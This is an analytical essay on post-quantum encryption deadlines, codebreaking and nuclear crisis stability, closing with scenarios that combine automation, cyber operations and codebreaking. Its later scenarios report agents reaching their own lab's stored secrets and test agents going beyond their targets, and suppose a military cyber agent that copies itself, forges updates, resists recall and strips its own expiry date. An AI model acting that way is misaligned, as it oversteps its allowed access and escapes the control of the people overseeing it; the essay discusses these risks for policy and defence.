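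Allied networks have a similar problem because the countries in them may not want to share one permanent secret key. American secure telephones have used an NSA public-key method called FIREFLY since the 1980s to agree on a fresh key for each call. If the United States upgrades its equipment before its allies do, they may have to use an older method to communicate with each other. The Pentagon therefore wants its new telephones and data links to remain compatible with those of its partners.

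Weapons stay in service much longer than office computers. The United States expects to fly the F-35 fighter into the 2080s and its B-52 bombers, which were all built by 1962, into the 2050s. A weapon may have several computers from different suppliers, each with its own method of checking updates. Some of these methods are secret, so nobody outside the programmes can count how many weapons would accept a forged update.

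### Mosca's inequality

The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for deciding when to replace encryption. Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years that replacement will take, and z the number of years until a codebreaking machine exists. Some data will become readable too early if:

x + y > z

A message sent on the last day before the replacement, y years from now, must stay secret until x + y years from now. If the machine arrives before then, anyone who recorded the message can read it while it still matters. The number of years of traffic at risk is x + y − z. If that number is larger than y, some messages already sent are also at risk.

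Suppose an American military network still uses elliptic curves to agree on keys and replaces them on the last day the Pentagon allows, 31 December 2031. Counting from the end of 2026, y is 5. If the codebreaking machine arrives at the end of 2035, z is 9. Under the US classification order of 2009, secrecy lasts 10 years by default if officials cannot set an earlier date, and up to 25 years for most other material. For information that must stay secret for 10 years, 10 + 5 − 9 leaves six years of traffic at risk, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2031.

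| How long the data must stay secret | Machine at the end of 2030 | Machine at the end of 2035 | Machine at the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years of traffic at risk | None | None |
| 10 years | 11 years | 6 years | 1 year |
| 25 years | 26 years | 21 years | 16 years |

The dates in the table are illustrative, and building a codebreaking machine by 2030 would require several large advances at once. But if such machines arrive in the 2030s, a network whose messages must stay secret for 25 years has probably already sent some that somebody will be able to read while they still need to be secret. Replacing the encryption faster would shorten the period at risk but would not protect messages an enemy has already recorded.

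The test gives the worst case. In practice, an enemy must have recorded the right traffic, and with a slow machine it could recover only a few dozen keys a year. But z could be much smaller if one of the AI discoveries that American agencies announced in December 2026 turned out to break deployed keys on ordinary computers rather than quantum ones. Nobody outside the agencies and companies involved can estimate z in that case.

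For signatures, what matters is how long a device stays in service, rather than how long data must stay secret. A radar that can only ever check RSA signatures and remains in use for 20 years will be open to forged updates if a quantum computer able to break RSA arrives in 10.

### Which deadline comes from which document

NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024: ML-KEM, ML-DSA and a second signature method, SLH-DSA. The US government has since issued several overlapping sets of deadlines, many of which treat national security systems separately. These are mainly systems that handle classified information or that military and intelligence operations depend on.

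President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026), on 22 June. Two days later Russell Vought, the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent agencies a memo on how to carry it out. *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026) repeats the order's dates of 2030 and 2031 and adds 2035 for the remaining systems.

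| Systems | Deadline | Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 | Use approved post-quantum methods | National security policy and the NSA's approved list |
| Most important other federal systems | End of 2030 | Post-quantum key agreement | The order and the memo |
| Most important other federal systems | End of 2031 | Post-quantum signatures | The order and the memo |
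| Remaining federal systems, except national security systems | 2035 | Finish replacement, depending on risk and available products | The memo only |
| Government contractors covered by a future rule | End of 2030 | Follow NIST's standards | The order, which requires only a proposed rule |
| All Pentagon systems, unless exempted | End of 2030 | Support post-quantum cryptography or be phased out by then | The Pentagon's strategy |
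| All Pentagon systems, unless exempted | End of 2031 | Use post-quantum cryptography | The Pentagon's strategy |

News coverage has mixed up these deadlines. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, writes that the order moved the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, but the order's 2030 date covers only key agreement on the most important systems. Matishak and Martin attribute the 2035 date to the order, which does not contain it. MeriTalk correctly attributes it to the memo.

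The 2030 and 2031 deadlines in the order and the memo do not apply to national security systems. Mondaq's *Migrating from traditional algorithms to post quantum cryptography* gives 2035 as the deadline for all of these systems to resist quantum computers, under an earlier presidential memorandum. The Pentagon's strategy, approved in April 2026, is therefore stricter for military systems than the government-wide rule. But its phrase "unless otherwise noted" allows exceptions, and no public list shows how many there will be.

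Replacing key agreement first makes sense because an enemy can record vulnerable traffic today and decrypt it later. Replacing signatures can wait until a quantum attack is close, but only if every device can switch in time.

### The NSA guidance of 2 December 2026

The NSA told owners and suppliers of national security systems to speed up the replacement at once. The most detailed account is iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. TLS, or Transport Layer Security, is the protocol that protects most web connections. The NSA asks organisations to:

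1. find out where they use cryptography;
2. move servers to TLS 1.3, turn on post-quantum key agreement and remove weaker options;
3. set up post-quantum certificate authorities, the services that vouch for other keys;
4. reissue certificates and sign software again with the new methods;
5. install suppliers' updates and switch off the old settings;
6. isolate and monitor anything that they cannot upgrade.

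Changing a server's settings may take a day, but the whole list will take months or years. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington, notes that some steps must happen in order, since nobody can issue post-quantum certificates before setting up the authority that signs them. The institute takes "immediately" to mean starting at once, and warns that organisations that try to finish at once will cause outages.

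The NSA allows servers that cannot run TLS 1.3 to use TLS 1.2 with the agency's previous list of approved methods. Its other stopgap is longer keys, such as 3,072-bit RSA. These might help against an attack that runs on ordinary computers and breaks only shorter keys, but the Pentagon does not count longer RSA keys as quantum-resistant.

The guidance keeps ML-KEM and ML-DSA at their highest strength, despite Anthropic's theoretical attack on the kind of lattice they use. In slides from March, Stern (2026) did not expect major changes to the NSA's list during the transition. For software and firmware (a device's built-in software), the list also includes signatures based on hash functions, which do not depend on lattices. The list has no lattice-free alternative for agreeing on keys, so a practical attack on ML-KEM would leave national security systems without an approved public-key replacement.

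### How far replacement has come

The web has moved faster than most government systems. Cloudflare reports that 73% of the human traffic on its network already uses post-quantum encryption, according to The Korea Times' *Why the race is on to protect encryption*. Browser makers and large cloud companies did much of this through updates users never noticed. The figure covers only one company's network, so it is not evidence about military radios or weapons. It also measures only protection against traffic being recorded now and decrypted later, so a connection can count even if the website still proves its identity with an elliptic-curve signature.

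No comparable public figure exists for the US armed forces. The Pentagon is still compiling an inventory of its cryptography, and in its strategy it expects nearly every deployed military asset to be affected in some way. Certification could also slow the work. By September 2026, only 16 post-quantum products had passed the main federal test for cryptographic modules, according to the R Street Institute. The June order gave NIST 180 days, until 19 December, to speed up that process.

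NIST cryptographer Dustin Moody told The Korea Times that past changes of encryption took 10 to 15 years. At that pace, a change that began with the 2024 standards would finish between 2034 and 2039, after the Pentagon's deadline. The earlier changes had less political pressure behind them, but they also involved fewer devices.

America's allies have set similar dates for moving to quantum-safe encryption. In 2025, Britain's NCSC advised organisations to move their most important systems by 2031 and the rest by 2035. The EU's 2025 roadmap sets a target of the end of 2030 for high-risk uses, and Australia's cyber agency wants the old methods gone by then. NATO's 2024 quantum strategy also includes moving the alliance's cryptography to quantum-safe methods, but its public summary gives no date. Otto reports that after the American warning, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, urged organisations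 with sensitive data to move faster but still recommended a "measured approach" for most users.

China and Russia have their own public-key standards, but both countries' current signature standards use elliptic curves, so a quantum computer would break those too. China began asking cryptographers for new post-quantum methods in February 2025 instead of adopting NIST's. A Russian standards committee has also been working on replacements. Neither country has published a timetable for its armed forces, and the methods their militaries use are mostly secret. Outsiders therefore cannot say which side would have more to lose from a quantum computer able to break codes in 2030.

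China has also invested heavily in quantum key distribution. Krelina ranks China and the EU as leaders in early networks of this kind, including satellite links. The Pentagon considers the technology a new security risk and has therefore ruled it out as a defence against quantum computers. Long links on land usually need relay stations that handle the keys, and the two parties still need another method to verify each other's identity.

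### Swapping algorithms in old hardware

No one can be sure that today's replacements will last, so agencies also want cryptographic agility, the ability to change a system's cryptography quickly. In an agile system, an administrator can select a new method in a settings file, and the program loads it without a rewrite. Vought adds that the systems that store and manage keys must handle the new keys too, since an agile program is little help if its key store accepts only RSA.

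Two devices also need to agree on which encryption method to use. An attacker may be able to interfere with this negotiation and trick both into choosing the old, broken method. To prevent such a downgrade attack, owners have to disable the old method, which cuts off any ally or supplier who has not yet upgraded. A commander might therefore have to choose between communicating with them over a vulnerable link and having no link to them.

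Old hardware limits agility more severely. When they start, many devices check their software using a public key or method that the manufacturer fixed permanently in a chip. The NSA warns that buyers who accept such protection when it is vulnerable may have to replace the hardware later, according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026). A server might need only a new circuit board, but replacing hardware in orbit could mean waiting for the next satellite. The Pentagon's strategy calls for retiring space systems that cannot be fixed by the deadline.

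Another obstacle is the size of post-quantum signatures. An ML-DSA signature at the strength the NSA requires is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for a signature using a 384-bit elliptic curve. Over a radio link that carries 2,400 bits a second, sending the signature alone would take about 15 seconds instead of a third of a second. Engineers can sign fewer messages or use symmetric keys, but they have to redesign and test the link. An old processor also may not have enough memory for ML-DSA.

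Even a device that can accept new software has to be upgraded while its old signature check is still secure. The update that installs post-quantum signatures must carry a signature the device already recognises, usually RSA or elliptic-curve. Once an enemy can forge those signatures, the device cannot tell the real upgrade from a fake one, and technicians may have to visit each aircraft, radar or ship to install the upgrade by hand.

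## Whether codebreaking makes war more or less likely

Codebreaking has helped bring a country into one world war, shorten another and produce a naval arms treaty. How it would affect a crisis between nuclear powers is less clear, because there is no public record of one nuclear power reading another's nuclear orders during a crisis.

In *Strategic Stability and Emerging Russian and Chinese Technologies*, Krause, Peh and Warren ask three questions about any new military technology: whether it changes the advantages that states have or think they have, whether it makes states less certain about one another, and whether it affects how they communicate. Codebreaking can do all three, and its effects depend heavily on whether the rival knows about it.

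### How reading a rival's orders could tempt a state to attack

If a nuclear-armed state broke its rival's codes and learned where the rival's mobile missiles were, its leaders might conclude that they could destroy the missiles before the rival could retaliate. If the rival was replacing its encryption, the leaders would also know that the opportunity would soon end. Lindsay (2020), in *Surviving the Quantum Cryptocalypse*, calls such a period a window of vulnerability and warns that it tempts states to exploit it.

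A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. If the rival has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, five would survive. Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is only 37%. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. A broken code might reveal all of them at once, but the rival could also hide them all again by changing its keys and moving them.

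Broken codes would reveal less about missile submarines, because they usually receive messages on patrol without sending any. Krelina doubts the boldest claims that quantum sensors could find them directly. Sensors on satellites will not be precise enough. In theory, a quantum magnetometer working at its limit could detect a submarine from about 10 kilometres away, while a conventional one can do so from several hundred metres. Even then, covering a million square kilometres of ocean would take more than 3,000 quantum sensors. Quantum navigation could also help submarines stay deep for longer. Krelina sees a greater imbalance between India and Pakistan, because India's larger quantum programme could give it better surveillance and more secure communications.

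Codebreaking could also lead to war without a disarming strike, by making both sides overconfident. Lindsay and the political scientist Erik Gartzke described this problem in a 2017 article on cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. A state that has secretly hacked its rival's command system feels stronger and takes a harder line. The rival doesn't know it is weaker, so it refuses to back down. The first state cannot prove its advantage without revealing the weakness, which the rival would then fix.

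For example, suppose the codebreaking state puts its chance of winning a war at 80%, and the rival, unaware of the break, puts its own at 50%. These add up to 130%. Each side wants a settlement at least as good as what it expects from fighting, so no division of the disputed prize can satisfy both unless they expect their combined losses from the war to be at least 30% of the prize's value. Losses in a nuclear war would be far greater than that, which is a good reason to doubt that either side would choose one. Losses in a conventional war might be below 30%, and that war could then escalate.

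The same intelligence can reassure a military about a rival's intentions and tempt it into a more aggressive strategy, as the US Navy's Cold War experience shows. Around 1980, secret sources, apparently including taps on Soviet undersea cables, convinced the Navy that the Soviet fleet would keep its missile submarines in protected waters near home and use much of its strength to defend them. This was a cautious plan, meant to preserve the Soviet ability to retaliate. The Navy responded by planning to hunt those submarines during a conventional war.

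### When a state fears that its messages are no longer secret

A government that suspects its codes have been broken may fear that its forces will soon be vulnerable and decide to use them first. Historians know of no war that began this way, and a government has safer options, such as changing its keys or dispersing its missiles. But some of these options can alarm other states, which may not be able to tell whether a government is dispersing its missiles to protect them or to prepare an attack.

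Going silent has the same drawback. Before the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, German commanders sent their orders by courier and telephone instead of radio. The Allies relied on reading messages encrypted with Enigma, Germany's main cipher machine, and the attack surprised them. In a nuclear crisis, a state that suddenly could no longer read a rival's messages might assume that the rival was about to attack.

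Leaders might also hand authority down in advance. Krause and colleagues cite a 2023 study of wargames in which teams with cyber weaknesses in their nuclear command systems were willing to "sacrifice safety and control" in the hope of deterring the enemy. They turned to automation and "dead hand orders", which would take effect if the enemy cut off their leaders. These weaknesses were not broken codes, but a government that distrusted its encryption would face a similar choice.

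The fear of forged orders could be more dangerous than the fear of eavesdropping. If leaders fear that an enemy could fake an order to stand down, they could tell commanders to ignore any recall that arrives after a certain point. This would defeat the forgery, but it would also prevent the leaders from stopping an attack themselves after that point.

Governments need to trust each other's messages too. The original hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, encrypted messages with tapes of random key material that each side delivered to the other through its embassy. No computer, including a quantum computer, can break a message encrypted this way if the key is truly random and nobody copies or reuses it.

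### Attacking a codebreaker first

In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. A government could in theory attack a rival's quantum computer for a similar reason, but it would have less to gain, because any country can replace its encryption but none can make itself immune to nuclear weapons. An attack would make more sense as a way to protect old messages that the rival had already recorded, since new encryption cannot protect those.

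The attacker would also have to find the machine. Krelina notes that quantum systems, unlike nuclear or space programmes, do not necessarily need large physical infrastructure. A codebreaking method that ran on ordinary computers would be even harder to destroy, since its owner could keep copies anywhere.

Sabotage is more plausible than bombing, because Stuxnet damaged Iran's centrifuges without leading to war. Governments can also withhold parts and materials. Some quantum computers need helium-3 for cooling, and nearly all the commercial supply comes from the decay of tritium, most of it produced by states for nuclear weapons. Krelina warns that export restrictions on helium-3 could become a serious constraint. They would hinder superconducting machines much more than neutral-atom ones.

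### How codebreaking can prevent a war

Lindsay points out that attacking codes can help the defender in a war. A state planning a surprise attack needs secure codes to hide its preparations, and a defender who can read the attacker's messages has time to get ready. If the attacker expects this, it may call off the attack.

Codebreaking can also expose a bluff. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, Japan demanded a fleet 70% as large as the American one. Herbert Yardley's codebreaking office in New York read a telegram in which Tokyo told its delegates to accept 60% if they had to. The American negotiators held out for 60% and got it, in a treaty that limited the largest warships for more than a decade. They might have succeeded anyway, but because of the telegram they knew that firmness would probably not wreck the talks. In 1931 Yardley revealed the story in a book, which caused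 an outcry in Japan.

The best-known examples of reassurance in the nuclear age come from spies. In November 1983, some Soviet officials feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack. Rainer Rupp, an East German agent at NATO headquarters, later said he had reported that NATO was not preparing for war. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer working for Britain, told the British how frightened Soviet officials had been, which helped persuade Western leaders to take the fear seriously. Decrypted messages could supply the same kind of evidence without relying on one person's word.

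Decrypted messages could help with a false alarm only if analysts read them within minutes, which a slow quantum computer would rarely allow. Even if the messages looked ordinary, an attack would still be possible, because the orders might have been sent another way.

If reading a rival's messages can calm a crisis, stronger encryption can make a crisis harder to calm. Krause and colleagues expect a Chinese quantum communication network to make intelligence gathering much harder for the United States and its allies. They treat this mainly as an advantage for China, but the network could also deprive Washington of evidence that China was showing restraint.

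### The cost of protecting the source

In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a coded telegram proposing an alliance with Mexico if the United States entered the First World War. Germany would support Mexico in recovering Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. British naval codebreakers read part of the telegram within a day, but Britain waited more than five weeks before giving it to the American government. Sharing it at once could have alerted Germany that Britain had broken its code. It might also have revealed that Britain was tapping an American diplomatic cable, which Germany had used with Washington's permission.

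Britain avoided both problems by obtaining the copy that the German embassy in Washington had forwarded to Mexico City by commercial telegraph. American newspapers published the telegram on 1 March, Zimmermann admitted two days later that it was genuine, and the United States declared war on 6 April. German submarines were already sinking American ships, so historians disagree about how much the telegram influenced the American decision. To the extent that it did, codebreaking widened the war by accurately revealing a hostile plan.

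In 1927, British ministers quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet Union then switched its diplomatic messages to keys meant for a single use, and British codebreakers could no longer read the most important ones.

During the Second World War, Britain kept its reading of Enigma secret by strictly limiting the decrypts to a small number of commanders. Before attacking supply ships bound for German forces in North Africa, the British often sent an aircraft where the ships' crews would see it, so that Germany would think the aircraft had found the ships. This took time and could let a ship escape. The decrypts did not clearly identify Coventry as a target in time for the 1940 bombing, so the famous story that Churchill let the city be destroyed to protect the secret is almost certainly false.

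Harry Hinsley, a Bletchley Park veteran and official historian, estimated that intelligence from Enigma and other ciphers shortened the war by at least two years. But in February 1942 Germany gave its Atlantic submarines a version of Enigma with a fourth rotor, and the British could not read their messages for about ten months.

Secrecy also limits how far codebreaking can calm a crisis. A government might know from decrypted messages that its rival was not preparing to attack, but be unable to explain to its public, its allies or most of its officers why it was not mobilising its own forces.

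### Lindsay's case for cautious optimism

Lindsay calls the quantum threat a self-denying prophecy, because people who believe the warning work to stop it from coming true. He compares it to the British politician Stanley Baldwin's claim in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". Such fears encouraged the Royal Air Force to build the air defences that won the Battle of Britain in 1940. Lindsay expected warnings about quantum computers to lead people to replace their encryption in the same way.

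He also argues that decrypting messages does not by itself give a state an intelligence advantage. Its agencies have to obtain the right messages, work out what they mean and get the results to someone who can use them. The target can respond by moving its most valuable secrets to isolated networks or keeping them off computers.

The battle for Crete in May 1941 supports this part of his argument. The Allied commander, Bernard Freyberg, received detailed decrypts of the German plan for an airborne invasion and still lost the island. Some historians say that secrecy rules kept him from moving troops to the airfield where the Germans broke through. Others say he misread a decrypt and expected a larger attack by sea. On either account, the army could not make full use of what the codebreakers gave it.

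Lindsay described three ways the race between quantum computers and new encryption could end. The last column applies each to the situation in late 2026.

| When the machine arrives | What an attacker could read | Lindsay's view in 2020 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new encryption | Current and old messages | Least likely | Possible for systems that upgrade late |
| Soon after the new encryption | Old messages that still matter | Worth taking seriously | Likely for 25-year secrets if the machine comes in the 2030s |
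| Long after the new encryption | Nothing of value | Far more likely than the first | Plausible for secrets that soon go stale |

Much of what has happened since 2020 supports Lindsay. The new standards exist, most human traffic on Cloudflare's network already uses post-quantum encryption, and the Pentagon has set deadlines for its own systems. But he relied on the estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million qubits, and newer designs need less than a twentieth of that. He expected replacing military encryption to be long and complicated, and so far it has been.

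AI is a bigger problem for Lindsay's argument. He thought cryptographers would have plenty of warning because companies were developing quantum computers largely in public. A mathematical discovery made with AI could come with no warning. In 2026 American companies told their government about the weaknesses they had found, and the government urged everyone to upgrade, so the process he described worked. But a hostile intelligence agency that made the same discovery would keep it secret. Anthropic's theoretical attack on lattices suggests that the new encryption may also need replacing one day.

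Krause and colleagues were similarly optimistic before these discoveries. They wrote that post-quantum cryptography was largely dealing with the codebreaking problem, and they worried more that quantum computers might speed up China's automated decision support. Lindsay's point about organisations has held up best of his arguments because it applies whether the codebreaker uses a quantum computer or AI.

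### Whether suspicion alone can do harm

Krause and colleagues note that an advantage can make war more attractive even if it is not real, as long as leaders believe in it. A suspected break in encryption might likewise do harm even if no break has occurred. The American warnings of 2 December 2026 were a small test of this, because they gave the public reason to suspect a break but no proof of one.

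Torpey reported that Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve signatures, fell from about $59,300 shortly after Cloudflare chief Matthew Prince's posts that night to about $50,900 the next morning. James Butterfill of the investment firm CoinShares attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptography, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026).

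If a break would make bitcoin worthless and nothing else had affected the price, a 14% fall would mean that traders had raised their estimate of the chance of a break from almost zero to about 14%. They probably raised it by less, because cryptocurrency exchanges closed more than $2.2 billion of bets made with borrowed money, all within 24 hours, and such forced sales push prices down further. Bitcoin had also lost a third of its value over three months, according to The Blaze's *Bitcoin price plummets as NSA warns AI is already capable of ‘impacting’* (2026).

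European share indices barely moved during the panic, as HeadTopics' *Bitcoin Falls to $52,670 After US Security Agencies Urge Encryption Upgrades* reported, even though banks and shops also depend on public-key cryptography. One likely reason is that a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment, while nobody can reverse a bitcoin transaction. Some investors saw an opportunity in Cloudflare, whose shares rose 15%, as Landymore (2026) noted in *The CEO of Cloudflare Is “Vagueposting About the End of the Internet”*.

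The lack of detail also left people guessing about what was at risk. According to The Block, the investor Nic Carter suggested that either a laboratory had found a faster way to attack the older methods with ordinary computers, or the NSA was worried about the lattice result. The first would threaten the old encryption and the second would threaten its replacement, so someone trying to protect a system could not tell from the warning alone which to distrust.

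The episode shows that suspicion can cause losses within hours, but it is weak evidence about war. Traders gain by selling before others do, and can sell in seconds, whereas a government has reason to strike first only if it believes that waiting would leave it unable to retaliate. If it is wrong, it risks destruction.

Governments have also made the opposite mistake and trusted codes that had been broken. The German navy investigated several times whether the Allies were reading Enigma, and each time its experts blamed the losses on something else, such as spies or radar. Germany kept using the machine until the end of the war.

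## Scenarios in which automation, cyber operations and codebreaking combine

Automation, cyber operations and codebreaking could combine in five scenarios. In one, a government that wrongly trusts its codes may act on an enemy's false data. In another, a government may hand authority to machines because it wrongly distrusts its codes. Each scenario requires several conditions to hold at once, and would probably fail at the condition least likely to hold.

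### Forged data enters an automated force

Suppose an attacker breaks into an air-defence network and adds the track of a missile that does not exist. This would start a fight only if the data looked genuine, the defending system acted without checking another source, and nobody noticed the deception in time.

Attackers can already reach some military networks, and with a stolen password they can make false data look genuine without breaking any code. Nobody has publicly shown how to forge signatures made with modern keys, but attacks on old keys are improving. AI agents at Google DeepMind found a faster way to forge signatures made with 1,024-bit RSA keys, according to the Russian-language article *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026). RSA signature methods add fixed data, called padding, to each message before signing it to make forgery harder. The agents showed that padding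 gives no protection if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more. They improved on the best known attack by a factor of 1,600. The result does not threaten keys of 2,048 bits or more, and 1,024-bit keys are obsolete, but a device that cannot accept a new key may still accept signatures made with an old one.

Warning systems are most vulnerable where they have no second source to check a reading against. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* explains that modern warning networks combine many sensors, so software can discard a reading that the others contradict. An attacker would achieve more by breaking into the centres that process all the data, though these are much harder to enter. The article describes data manipulation as the kind of cyberattack with the greatest risk of escalation. Operators at least know that something is wrong if a centre shuts down, but they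 may believe false data.

An attacker might need months to prepare forged warning data, but the automated reply could take seconds. Operators would lose control because they would believe the data, and the system might fire before anyone doubted it. A second warning source that shares no network or keys with the first could expose the forgery. A government could also limit the damage by letting its automatic systems shoot down missiles but not attack the launchers.

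### Leaders stop trusting their communications

In a crisis, leaders who suspect that an enemy can block or fake their orders might authorise lower commanders or machines to retaliate. The best evidence is the wargame that Krause and colleagues cite, which 580 players played in 115 teams (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023).

Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a border region. The researchers randomly gave some teams a secret way to disable the rival's nuclear command system. They told some teams that the rival had the same ability against them. In a second, more violent round, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces. No team used nuclear weapons in the first round, but some did in the second:

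| Who could disable the other side's nuclear command system | Teams that used nuclear weapons in the second round |
|---|---|
| Only the team | 21% |
| Both sides | 11% |
| Only the rival | None |
| Neither side | None |

Only teams that could disable the rival's system used nuclear weapons, so overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. Fear did not lead vulnerable teams to strike first. Among players whose team was vulnerable and could not disable the rival's system, 60% in the first round and 48% in the second said the vulnerability made them more restrained with nuclear weapons.

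But many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by delegating the decision in advance or automating it. One team told its lower commanders to launch a nuclear strike after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system. Under that order, a cyberattack that killed nobody could start a nuclear war. A spying operation might also start one if the commanders mistook it for an attack.

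The game probably overstates the danger. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a worst case, in which the cyberattack would probably work and nobody knew how to prevent it. Real command systems have more backups than the one in the game. Only 16% of the players had nuclear expertise, and no opponent responded to their choices. Fear of AI in general may also matter less than a specific weakness. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes 2023 crisis simulations in which experienced players did not observably change their strategy according to how much AI their rival used.

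Still, most of the conditions exist today. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and Russia reportedly still maintains Perimeter. Leaders need only suspect that someone has broken their codes, and the American warnings of December 2026 gave them a reason to. The missing condition is a severe crisis in which leaders decide to delegate. That decision is the least certain step in the scenario, because they could wait, use couriers or rely on submarines instead. Waiting becomes less attractive as leaders lose confidence that their forces would survive a first strike, which is why Horowitz emphasizes second-strike forces so heavily.

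Leaders could pre-delegate launch authority within hours, and a false alarm might then lead to a launch within minutes. Humans would lose the ability to stop the launch, because the people who could call it off would have given up that power or lost contact. Automation might also bring back the weakness leaders wanted to escape. According to an article in War on the Rocks, attackers could hack an automated launch system, and people would find one based on machine learning harder to understand than Perimeter's fixed rules. A backup channel that does not use the suspect encryption would remove much of the reason to delegate. If leaders delegated anyway, they could make the authority expire after a few hours.

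### A codebreaking method leaks

An AI system might find a practical way to break RSA or elliptic-curve keys on ordinary computers, and someone might then leak or steal the method. Many targets still use these keys. Theft is plausible, since OpenAI failed to keep its own agents out of its stored secrets in July 2026. The least certain part of this scenario is whether such a method can be found, because nobody has published one, though the December discoveries remain secret.

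Researchers at the University of California San Diego and the French institute Inria have published an attack that shows what a partial break might look like. It works against "textbook" RSA, in which a device applies its private key to any number it receives, without padding. The attacker sends the device billions of chosen numbers, collects the answers and then does a very large computation. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attack reduces the work for a 2,048-bit key from 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. A computer doing a billion billion operations a second would need 39 years instead of 160 million for that key, and 37 seconds instead of two weeks for a 1,024-bit key.

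Some smart cards, security tokens and software-signing systems still use textbook RSA. But a device answering 1,000 queries a second would take almost 12 days to answer a billion, and a watchful operator would probably block them. Other experts had not yet reviewed the paper when Tom's Hardware reported on it.

An attacker can also share the computation for a demanding attack across many targets. DeepMind's agents found a way to do this for keys of the same length, so breaking each additional 1,024-bit key takes about one-thirtieth as much computation as with earlier methods.

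Keeping a method secret is hard because the people who protect computer systems need to know about it. Cloudflare's Matthew Prince, for example, received a private briefing before he posted his warnings in December. Suppose 50 people know the method and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one of them leaks it that year.

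News of a discovery can also spread inaccurately and without the method. The November rumour about RSA grew partly from a comment by Scott Aaronson repeating talk that one or both leading laboratories had found a fast way to factor large numbers. He later struck it out, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026).

A thief could copy a codebreaking method in seconds and perhaps use it within days, while the victims would need years to replace their encryption. People would lose the ability to stop the method's use once it was public, because nobody could withdraw it. Hybrid encryption would weaken the attack if its newer algorithm remained secure, and cryptographic agility would make the replacement faster.

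### A military cyber agent spreads beyond recall

For this scenario to happen, a government would have to release an agent that can choose its own route through enemy networks. The agent would then have to go beyond its target, copy itself faster than defenders could remove the copies, and keep running despite its owner's attempts to recall it. Test agents went beyond their targets in 2026, but nobody has publicly documented a military agent doing so. Lasting self-copying is the least likely of these steps, because large models need a lot of computing power and are slow to transfer.

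Codebreaking would make the agent harder to contain. If the agent could forge signatures, it could install copies of itself as trusted software updates. The owner might also hesitate to build in a stop command that an enemy could forge.

An agent could cross many networks in hours, while investigators might need days or weeks to find out who had released it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* cites a warning by the policy researcher Chris Meserole that if another state mistook a military AI accident for aggression, de-escalation would be exceedingly difficult. A government whose agent had acted without orders would have to explain that it had not ordered the attack, but its denial would not settle the question, because a guilty government would also deny it.

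People would first lose the ability to understand an AI agent, and then the ability to stop it. An expiry date would help with stopping it. Stuxnet's makers programmed it to stop spreading on 24 June 2012, but by 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers, so the date limited how long it could spread but not how far. An agent that can rewrite its own software might remove such a date. It would be safer to make the agent depend on something outside itself, such as a password that its owner has to renew every hour.

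### Quantum sensors, quantum links and AI form one chain

*Entangled Frontiers*, a primer by Wenting He that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published in July 2026, describes how quantum technologies and AI could one day connect detection to attack. Quantum sensors spread over a wide area would pick up very faint signals and send the data over quantum-secured links to a command centre. AI running on quantum hardware would analyse the data, predict the enemy's behaviour and send autonomous weapons to respond.

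| Part of the chain | Position in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum sensors | Magnetic navigation systems are entering the market | Background noise outside the laboratory |
| Quantum links | Early networks exist | Signal loss over long distances |
| AI on quantum hardware | Experimental | Errors and slow data transfer |
| Autonomous weapons | Some are in use | Recognising targets reliably |

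According to the primer, most of the military implications are speculative, and near- to medium-term effects are likely to be "incremental rather than revolutionary". One of the earliest uses will probably be navigation without satellite signals. AI filters noise out of a quantum magnetometer's readings and matches the remaining signal to a map of the Earth's magnetic field. This would help aircraft and submarines navigate but would not take decisions away from people.

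Quantum machine learning, which means running part of a machine-learning program on a quantum computer, is the weakest part of these scenarios. Quantum computers may represent some complicated probability distributions more efficiently than ordinary computers can. A quantum model might also perform as well as an ordinary model while using fewer parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For certain methods, mathematicians have proved that a trained model can also work on data it has not seen. These advantages might help with small but difficult problems, such as coordinating a swarm of drones. But Wenting He reports that no quantum model has yet outperformed the best ordinary AI in a real-world demonstration.

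Large datasets are a particular problem because they take so long to load. A terabyte contains eight trillion bits, so a machine that loaded one bit every microsecond would need about three months to load it. Loading many bits in parallel would be faster, but a sensor network would keep producing new data.

Even a perfect quantum processor might save little time in an attack. Suppose analysis takes one minute, human approval takes nine and missile flight takes 20. Instant analysis would cut the total from 30 minutes to 29. Quantum links would protect the encryption keys but would not deliver the message any faster. The only way to save much more time before launch is to remove human approval, and a government could do that with ordinary computers today.

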